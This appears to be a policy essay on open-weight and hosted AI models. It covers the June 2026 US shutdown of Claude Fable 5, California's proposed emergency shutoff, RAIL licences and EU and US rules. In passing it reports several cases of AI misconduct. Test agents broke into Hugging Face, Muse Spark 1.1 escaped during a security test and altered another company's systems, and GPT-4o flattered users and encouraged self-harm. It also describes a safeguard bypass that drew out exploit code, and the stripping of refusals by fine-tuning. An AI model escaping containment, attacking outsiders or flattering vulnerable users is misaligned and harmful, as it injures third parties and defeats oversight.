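Uncertainty about how much harm a model will do is a reason to delay publishing it, because a developer who waits can still publish the model later but can't get it back once it's out. This argument from irreversibility is strongest when the possible harm is severe and somebody is likely to learn more about it soon.

It also means a single assessment before release isn't enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing a model again when it changes significantly. People can use the new results to decide what to prepare for, but developers can't recall copies that are already in circulation.

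Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Small companies and researchers permanently lose the benefits they would have had while waiting. Withholding also prevents less harm if a rival will soon publish a similar model. If release adds $1.5 million of harm a year, as in the second row of the worked example, but an equivalent open model would have appeared five months later anyway, the release is responsible for only about $625,000 of harm. However, every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and if none of them released a model on that basis, an equivalent open model might appear much later.

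AISI takes a more hopeful view of the lag between closed and open models, calling it "preparation time". Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone without safeguards. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this time.

The Glasswing figures show how little time that is. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May 2026. By 2 November, more than five months later, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws it had reported, including some reported after May. Even if all 629 had been reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by that date would still have been unpatched. A few of those reports were probably mistaken, and maintainers may have fixed the most dangerous flaws first. But people still have to install the patches, and jyn argues that this is now the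 hard part, because AI has made finding and fixing flaws much faster.

An organisation with paid staff, such as Mozilla, can do a lot in four to seven months, but a volunteer who maintains a software library alone, or a hospital with equipment it can't easily update, can do much less.

In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit powerful hacking tools to well-intentioned users.

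Open release may help some of the defenders that programmes like Glasswing leave out. Z.ai argues that small security teams need open tools. They can run GLM-5.3 on their own code without asking permission or sending the code to another company. But another tool for finding flaws does little to help maintainers who can't keep up with the reports they already have.

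## Who can change or switch off a hosted model?

The provider of a hosted model decides which version to run and when to switch it off, and a security team that relies on the model has to accept those decisions. A team that has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it whatever Z.ai does next.

Stallman objects to service as a software substitute, which means doing your own computing on somebody else's server. Users of Claude Fable 5 had reason to share his objection in June 2026, when Anthropic launched the model with covert limits on what it could do. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down by the day after the launch. Complaining worked, but users could do nothing else, and those who hadn't heard about the limits might have concluded that the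 model was worse than they had hoped.

The Free Software Foundation makes a similar complaint about schools. In *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software*, Kooyman (2026) describes schools and colleges that replaced their own internal services with proprietary ones and now have problems whenever the companies providing them do. She reports that Google has told schools they will lose Google Search if they refuse its AI.

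Stallman's argument is mainly about the operator. In June 2026, however, a government forced the operator's hand.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone |
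| 26 June | The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 came back |

The order was an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those who work for Anthropic.

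CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer in Chicago. To be sure of excluding them all, Anthropic had to disable the models for all users.

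The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team reportedly told the White House about this.

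Anthropic obeyed but objected on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It doubted that any provider could build safeguards that nobody could get around, and argued that recalling a model over one narrow gap would therefore stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

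Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the directive did not cover. All the models it tested could write the same exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the shutdown withheld almost nothing from an attacker. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it confidentially filed to go public that same month. The government had at first given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little they could use to check the company's account.

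People also disagreed about the motive for the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some saw it as punishment, because the Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own publicity, writing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

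### The model that came back

Mythos 5 returned first. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commerce Department letter that cleared it for "certain trusted partners" while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For several days, the government allowed some organisations to use the version with fewer safeguards while the public still had no access to the safer-guarded Fable 5. This makes sense if the main concern was who had access, but it meant that ordinary customers waited longest.

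The Commerce Department lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests.

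It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter wrongly stops more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer who returned to Fable 5 on 1 July therefore got a more restricted service than before. The company and the government had negotiated the change, and the programmer could only accept it or stop using the model.

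The episode may also lead providers to collect more information about their users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. A provider with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. But it would have to ask everyone for proof of citizenship, and an order aimed only at foreigners would be much easier to keep in force because fewer American customers would complain.

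### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

Companies routinely withdraw models to run newer ones, though governments seldom withdraw them. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and it did so on 13 February, after about two weeks' notice.

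OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was several hundred thousand people. Some preferred its writing, and some treated it as a companion. They campaigned under the slogan "keep4o", but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

OpenAI had reasons beyond saving money to retire GPT-4o. After its April 2025 update, the model had flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and families had sued the company over suicides in which they alleged the model had played a part. People who worry about vulnerable users could reasonably see the retirement as a safeguard. If OpenAI had published the weights, several hundred thousand people, including those the model was harming, could easily have paid somebody to keep a copy running.

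Still, many of the protesters were adults who had used the model for months without apparent harm. OpenAI could decide for all of them at once, without having to show that the model's successor suited them better.

### The Pentagon as an unhappy user

The United States military has far more bargaining power than a ChatGPT subscriber, yet it has made much the same complaint. According to Kahn, the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow use of their models "for any lawful purpose". That is nearly freedom 0, with the word "lawful" added. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Courthouse News reports that Anthropic later claimed the Defense Department had already agreed to its conditions.

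In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the military from using its models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work.

Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling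 stood.

A user who depends on a program that somebody else can alter is in a weak position. The judges accepted that this was true even of the Pentagon, which gives Stallman's argument some unexpected support. His remedy would be for the military to run a copy of the weights on its own computers. That would stop the developer from changing or withdrawing the model later, but it would not remove any tendency the model had already learned in training, and hidden tendencies are hard to find even with the weights.

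Giving the military its own copy of the model would also remove a check on the Pentagon. Anthropic's exceptions were meant to protect people who were not its customers, such as Americans whom the government might watch. With its own copy, the military could train the model not to refuse as easily as anyone else could, and only the law would restrain it. Perhaps that is how it should be, since nobody elected Anthropic. But people who think a company shouldn't set limits for a government still need some other body to set them.

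### California's emergency shutoff

On 18 September 2026, a week before the appeals ruling, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order gave a group of experts two months to consider a shutoff and independent audits. It did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

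In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies, which it could not do. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, writes that Newsom revived parts of it because of alarm over incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue.

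Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, warns that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. Feasibility depends on what the switch has to stop. A provider can stop serving a model from its own computers, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 within hours of receiving the June directive. Stopping an agent that has already planted software on other people's machines is much harder. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* cautions that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

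The panel's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main ones are that the state should set baseline safety standards, independent testers should examine models throughout training and use, and companies should have verified plans for containing and shutting down a dangerous model. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

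Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, so the company would get the first chance to act. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

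The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### The argument from concentrated power

Before the panel had reported, Greg Farough, speaking for the Free Software Foundation, objected that a shutoff held by companies or an independent body would centralise power over people's computing. Hall reports that he called control over the technology we use "a fundamental part of software freedom", but he did not trust even a well-meaning independent organisation to verify that the switch worked. He asked the state to put the "freedom and dignity of the individual user" first.

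The events of June support this argument more strongly than Farough's short post does. Officials made an urgent decision on evidence they had not fully shared with the company, and a model that Anthropic says was serving hundreds of millions of people became unavailable the same evening. Even if the officials were acting in good faith, few of those people had any way to challenge them. A government could use the same power to silence or punish somebody, and this would be easier if the provider had built better tools for cutting people off.

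Farough's distrust of independent verifiers is less convincing. Someone who checks that a fire alarm works doesn't get to decide when to clear the building. But a verifier may be too friendly with the company it checks. Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The panel proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own. This probably wouldn't reassure Farough, because it would make auditors less dependent on the companies by giving the state more power over them.

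Dividing control of an off switch among several holders doesn't always make it safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company and a state agency each have a 2% chance of wrongly shutting down a model in a given year, that each would fail to act in 20% of real emergencies, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who can shut the model down | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | Nobody stops the model in an emergency |
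|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 2% | 20% |
| Either of them | 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% | 0.2² = 4% |
| Only both together | 0.02² = 0.04% | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |

California's panel proposes something close to the second row, since a company can always stop its own servers and the state could step in if the company refused. This greatly reduces the chance that nobody acts but doubles the chance of a wrongful shutdown. Adding the Commerce Department as a third holder would raise that chance to about 6%. In practice the holders' mistakes would not be independent, because a state agency would often rely on what the company told it.

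The harm from a wrongful shutdown also depends on how long it takes to reverse. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and Anthropic could not lawfully restore it for everyone until the government agreed. A law could require officials to give their reasons and let a court lift the order within days. This would answer much of the argument about concentrated power while still allowing the government to order shutdowns.

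In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the order as a chance for a needed public discussion. But it argued that the most immediate problems come from biased automated decisions, such as those about jobs, and not from science-fiction scenarios of rogue superintelligence.

An emergency shutoff would do almost nothing for someone rejected for a job by a biased program, who needs an explanation and a way to appeal. But by September, AI agents that weren't superintelligent had already broken into real companies, so the contrast with science fiction was out of date. California could address both problems.

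### The case for a public switch

Oversight includes the ability to stop a system, and a switch under public authority provides that ability. The provider of a hosted model can always turn it off. The free software movement usually compares a public switch with a world in which no one has such power over users, so its comparison doesn't apply to hosted models. Without a public switch, only the company can turn the model off, and it loses money whenever it does.

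Rejecting California's proposal would not have prevented the June shutdown either, because the federal government used export-control powers it already had. RAND found that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without them, officials have to improvise, and they may act too late or, as Anthropic believes happened in June, over something trivial. People who fear arbitrary power therefore have a reason to want a law that defines what counts as an emergency, who may declare one, and how a company can appeal.

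The case is strongest when third parties are at risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) considers events that would kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. It describes two ways they could happen. A malicious person might use AI to help build a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI system might escape its makers' control and acquire resources by itself. A rule that only the user may stop a model protects nobody in either case, because in the first the user wants the harm to happen and in the second there may be no user.

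In the Governor of California's September announcement, Jason Goldman, one of the state's four experts, said the order addresses who verifies a laboratory's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down. He presented both as matters for democratic oversight. Voters can remove a governor who misuses a shutdown power, and courts can overrule the governor, but users of GPT-4o had no such remedy against OpenAI.

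No one can centrally switch off a model that people have downloaded. A government could still order hosting companies to stop offering a dangerous open-weight model, which would cut off the many people who don't run it themselves, but it could not find every private copy. California could not give such an order to most of the companies that host Chinese models abroad.

This weakens both the case for a public switch and the case for open release. If a comparable open-weight model is available, shutting down a hosted one mostly inconveniences people who obey the law. The power to shut down a model is most useful when the dangerous ability exists only on a few companies' computers. For hacking, that period lasts four to seven months, based on the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind.

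### What a switch held by the user can stop

Hall reads Farough as saying that only the person using the software should be able to switch it off. Users of an ordinary chatbot already have this power, because they can close the window. The power matters more with agents, which may keep working for hours with access to somebody's files and accounts.

| Problem | User's switch on a hosted model | User's switch on a downloaded copy | Public authority's switch on a hosted model |
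|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own agent starts deleting files | Works if the user notices in time | Works if the user notices in time | Far too slow |
| The provider makes the model worse | User can leave, but can't restore the old version | User can keep the old version | No help |
| A company or government withdraws the model | No help | The copy keeps working | May be the cause |
| Somebody else uses the model for a crime | No help | No help | Works, though closing one account would be less drastic |
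| A developer's own test agents attack outsiders | No help, because the developer is the user | No help, for the same reason | Works if officials find out in time |

The last row is awkward for Hall's rule, which lets only users switch a model off. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was the user. Hugging Face had no say in whether the agents kept running, and under Hall's rule it never would.

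The second and third rows show that users mostly lack a way to keep a model running after somebody else decides to stop or change it, rather than an off switch. Only a copy of their own lets them keep it running. Nobody outside Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 working in June, whatever switches the law had given them. People running downloaded models were unaffected, though their models were probably weaker.

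Even a well-designed switch helps only if people know they need to use it. A duty to report within 48 hours would not have helped in the seven months before Anthropic discovered its models' earliest known attack, because the company did not yet know there was anything to report. Outside testers with continuous access might have noticed the attack sooner, which is one reason the panel's proposal for independent examination may matter more than its proposal for a switch.

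## Can a licence or a law keep the freedoms and forbid the harm?

Nobody can remotely switch off a model on its owner's computer, but a developer or a legislature can still forbid the owner to hurt people with it. The developer could put the ban in the model's licence, so that everyone may run, study, change and share the model except for certain harmful purposes. The free software movement objects to a ban in the licence but not to one in the law, even if both forbid the same act.

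### Why freedom 0 has no exceptions

Freedom 0 lets users run a program for any purpose. Stallman explains in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that this freedom restrains the developer and not the law. Someone who commits fraud with a free program is still guilty of fraud.

Some of his objections to use restrictions are practical. A licence condition against fraud adds nothing in a country where fraud is already a crime. A condition against torture would fail because developers have to enforce licences through the courts, and a state that tortures people will find a legal excuse to ignore the licence. He also doubts that copyright, the legal basis of free licences, lets developers restrict what people do with a program.

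People also disagree about what counts as harm. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spinal column. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals, so he would not want PETA to get its way. If many developers added restrictions of their own, users would have to check the licence of every component they relied on. Suppose a system has 500 components and each has an independent 1% chance of banning the user's task. The chance that none of them bans it is:

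0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

This argument is strong for an operating system but weaker for AI models. A product that relies on three models would have a 97% chance of avoiding every ban.

Stallman mainly objects that developers shouldn't have any power to control how people use their programs. He compares a program to a pen and argues that the seller shouldn't control what people write with it, even though they can use it to write an order to torture a dissident. But unlike a pen, a model that can build a working cyberattack supplies knowledge its user lacks.

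He does leave developers one way to influence how people use their work, which is to choose what the program can do. They needn't write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data is consistent with this, because the developer leaves something out and users may still try to put it back. So the movement's principles allow a developer to build safeguards into a model, but not to write them into its licence.

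### How a Responsible AI Licence works

The Responsible AI Licenses project, usually shortened to RAIL, wants developers to be able to restrict harmful uses of AI they share. BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote the first open licence of this kind for its BLOOM language models in 2022. Stability AI then adapted it for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The main clauses of the Stable Diffusion version are:

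| Clause | Effect | Does it fit the four freedoms? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of rights | Anyone may copy, change and share the model free of charge | Yes |
| Banned uses | Nobody may use the model for anything on an attached list | No, because freedom 0 covers every purpose |
| Redistribution | Anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, must impose at least the same bans | No, because recipients inherit the bans |
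| Outputs | The developer claims no rights in what the model produces, and the user is accountable for it | Yes |
| Updates | The developer reserves a right to restrict uses that break the licence, remotely if necessary | No, because it takes control of the copy away from the user |

The banned uses include exploiting children, harassing people, giving medical advice, and predicting whether somebody will commit fraud or another crime. The last ban would apply to a system like Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. The four freedoms did not help Rotterdam's welfare recipients, but a licence like this might if somebody enforced it.

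The redistribution clause works like copyleft, except that it passes on prohibitions as well as permissions. It is also vague about enforcement. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a customer of that company uses it to harass him. The licence requires the company to include the prohibitions as "an enforceable provision" in its own terms, but he can't tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to.

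Mitchell thinks a stronger licence could require each distributor to enforce the bans and report suspected breaches to the original developer, and could let victims sue directly. This last change would matter most, because victims usually have the best reason to sue.

### A judgement and a defence

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation's licensing and compliance manager declared these licences nonfree and unethical. The Foundation argues, in a summary reproduced in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), that any software licence that denies users their freedom is both "by definition". The licences are nonfree by the movement's definition, but a definition can't settle the ethical question for anyone who doesn't already accept Stallman's view of what developers owe users.

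The Foundation's other arguments are stronger. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the Foundation's complaint that the licences don't require developers to provide the training inputs, training settings or source code. A developer could call its licence responsible while keeping secret most of what an outsider would need to check the model. The Foundation also warns that a ban can stop people from using a program for the common good. The ban on medical advice, for example, might stop a clinic from offering a carefully tested assistant to patients who have no doctor nearby.

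Instead of use restrictions, the Foundation recommends public support for software that respects users' freedom, strong copyleft licences, and giving copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce them. These measures would not stop someone from harassing a neighbour, though they would help people who want better tools.

The best-known defence of the licences, *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023), predates this judgement. Writing for the RAIL Initiative, Muñoz Ferrandis argues that an ordinary open licence lets the public do whatever it likes, whereas a RAIL licence sets out the developer's concerns and passes them on to each new user. He expects the restrictions to become a community norm, much as programmers came to respect the GPL. He also sees the licences as a way to decentralise control, because everyone who redistributes the model can then enforce the restrictions.

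Muñoz Ferrandis wants to share oversight by letting many people restrain a model's users, while the Foundation wants to share it by letting many users control their own models. But he also writes that "enforcement is not a duty", so the company in Mitchell's example could keep its customer.

The comparison with the GPL is only partly encouraging, because misuse of a model can be harder to detect. A company that breaks the GPL often ships a product that others can buy and examine, but a threatening letter written with a model doesn't carry the model's name.

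### Can a developer own the weights?

A licence has force only if people need the developer's permission. American courts require a human author for copyright, but a program sets a model's weights automatically during training, so copyright may not cover them. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the design of the training. No court appears to have settled the question.

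Without copyright in the weights, a developer would have to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it, and somebody who got the weights from a file-sharing site might not have. Copyleft would have the same problem, so the Foundation's preferred licences may be no easier to enforce on weights than the ones it condemns.

Even if developers own the weights, breaking a use restriction might not infringe their copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an American appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used automated programs, which the game's terms forbade, broke a contract but didn't infringe copyright. The court reasoned that the banned act didn't involve any of the rights that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. Compensation for a broken contract generally depends on the other party's loss, and a developer that gave its model away loses little when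 a stranger misuses it. A court might order the stranger to stop, but only if someone can find them.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the bans are too vague to enforce. Kate Downing, who writes about open licensing, argued that courts would not enforce some of them. In *Vague No Ops*, Mitchell (2023) replied by asking where to find the rule that makes a vague licence term meaningless.

### Who would notice?

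A developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody notices one breach in ten, identifies the user in a fifth of those cases, and gets an effective court order against half of those users. Only one breach in a hundred would then lead to an effective order.

A licence has a much better chance of working against a large company, which has employees who might report a breach and a legal department that would rather avoid one. Mitchell points out that the threat of a lawsuit alone can work surprisingly well on people the developer can find. Licences are therefore most useful against organisations that want to do something harmful but legal. A Dutch city considering a fraud-prediction model, for example, would probably obey the licence. People who make child abuse images are already committing a serious crime, so a ban in a licence is unlikely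 to deter them. Stable Diffusion's licence forbade exploiting children from the beginning, but modified open-weight image generators still became the most common tools for making such images.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation. But they already had the weights, so Meta had no realistic way to stop them. The breach became known because the researchers published a paper on their work, which an army would not do if it wanted to keep such a project secret.

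Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work. Reasonable people may approve of that exception, but it shows that a company can change its licence's ban on military use whenever it wants, without asking anybody. Two months later the Free Software Foundation rejected the Llama 3.1 licence, arguing, as Slashdot reported, that the licence gave Meta powers that only democratically elected lawmakers should exercise.

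Most developers of leading open-weight models have not tried to impose such bans. R1, Qwen3, gpt-oss-120b, Olmo 3, Apertus and GLM-5.3 all carry the standard MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which permits any use, and Kimi K2 Thinking's modified MIT licence bans no use either. These seven are only a selection, but they include GLM-5.3, which CAISI considered the best open-weight model for hacking. Removing that model's refusals breaks no term of its licence, so it hardly matters in its case whether a court would enforce a RAIL licence.

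### Punishing the act

A law applies regardless of who owns the weights or what their licence permits, and it binds people who never agreed to a licence. Police can search a suspect's computer, which a developer cannot do. Legislators also have to answer to voters for what they forbid. These are good reasons to prefer a law to a licence, even for someone who doesn't accept all of Stallman's philosophy.

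The American Take It Down Act of 2025 is a law of this kind. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't restrict who may have an image generator, so a person who uses one to illustrate a children's book keeps all four freedoms.

Lawmakers can also ban tools that have hardly any purpose other than harm. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Such an offence would limit freedoms 0, 2 and 3 only for versions tailored to commit a crime, and wouldn't affect the general-purpose models they came from.

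Punishment works less well when the police can't find the offender, when the offender works for a foreign government, or when the harm is so great that a prison sentence is little comfort. It also won't deter a person who plans to die in an attack. These limits are the argument for regulating the release of the most dangerous models, which European lawmakers have tried to do without treating every open model as dangerous.

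### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who put a general-purpose model on the European market. They must document how they trained and tested it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

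| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

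To qualify as open under the Act, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, change and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code, so a model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

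The European Commission, which enforces these rules, said in its July 2025 guidelines that some common licence terms disqualify a model, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement that very large companies obtain a separate licence, which Meta imposes for Llama. But the guidelines appear to allow narrow restrictions that protect public safety or fundamental rights. A licence could therefore ban a dangerous use and still qualify as open in Europe, even though it would fail the test of freedom 0.

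The exemption treats openness as a form of oversight. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers reason that publishing the weights and the accompanying information ensures "high levels of transparency and openness", which reduces the need for further paperwork. This is only partly true, because weights don't contain the results of the developer's safety tests, and outsiders can't tell by reading them what the model will do. Lawmakers did recognise that weights reveal little about the training data, so open developers still have to summarise it.

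The Act also treats openness as a risk in models above a certain level of ability. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to notify the Commission, and the exemption no longer applies. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for a model whose developer plans to release it openly, because compliance may be harder after release.

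The threshold is easy to apply but doesn't measure danger directly. Olmo 3's training took about a tenth of that amount. DeepSeek's R1 began as a model called V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, its training required:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the threshold, although R1 was close to the frontier when DeepSeek released it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of factors such as its abilities and number of users, but it has to look at the model first.

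### Can the Commission reach a copy?

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

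A recall order could take effect the same day for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would only end the official download.

The Commission's powers can still affect a downloaded model indirectly. The threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to test the model before deciding whether to publish it. European authorities can also act against companies that sell services based on the model if those services break the rules.

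The hardest person for a licence or law to reach is someone who fine-tunes a private copy of a model to remove its refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For Olmo 3, whose training cost an estimated $1.6 million in computing, that would mean spending more than $500,000. Removing refusals by fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that. The threshold sensibly spares hobbyists the paperwork, but it also exempts criminals who strip out safeguards, so they would be subject only to the laws against what they do next.

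A developer with no business in Europe may also refuse to pay a fine. The Commission could then press European companies to stop using its models. The developer would lose customers, but this would not affect anyone who had obtained a copy privately.

### A review that leaves out open models

American policy has changed faster, and it is harder to describe because the government hasn't published all of it. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that openness also provides oversight, because more researchers can examine a model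 and repair its faults, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own.

The government had already set up a voluntary review. Xinhua reported that an executive order President Trump signed in June allows the government to get access to certain models within the 30 days before their release. On 4 August, officials described the details to the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be tested, according to people familiar with the matter. American open-weight models would be exempt. Executives told Ramkumar's newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, that skipping the review would be risky.

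Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. It isn't clear whether they did. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and on 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models it covered. So people outside the government and the companies concerned can't check how the government tests AI models.

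The reported exemption is backwards, because a test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Officials can test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then nobody can withdraw it.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no sense in letting Meta skip the tests for version 1.2 because of a business decision to publish it.

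People who oppose testing open models often argue that it would be pointless, since users can remove whatever safeguards the tests approve. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers. That reply is weak, because the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts and block them. A better reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test what users could do with the unprotected model before it is released.

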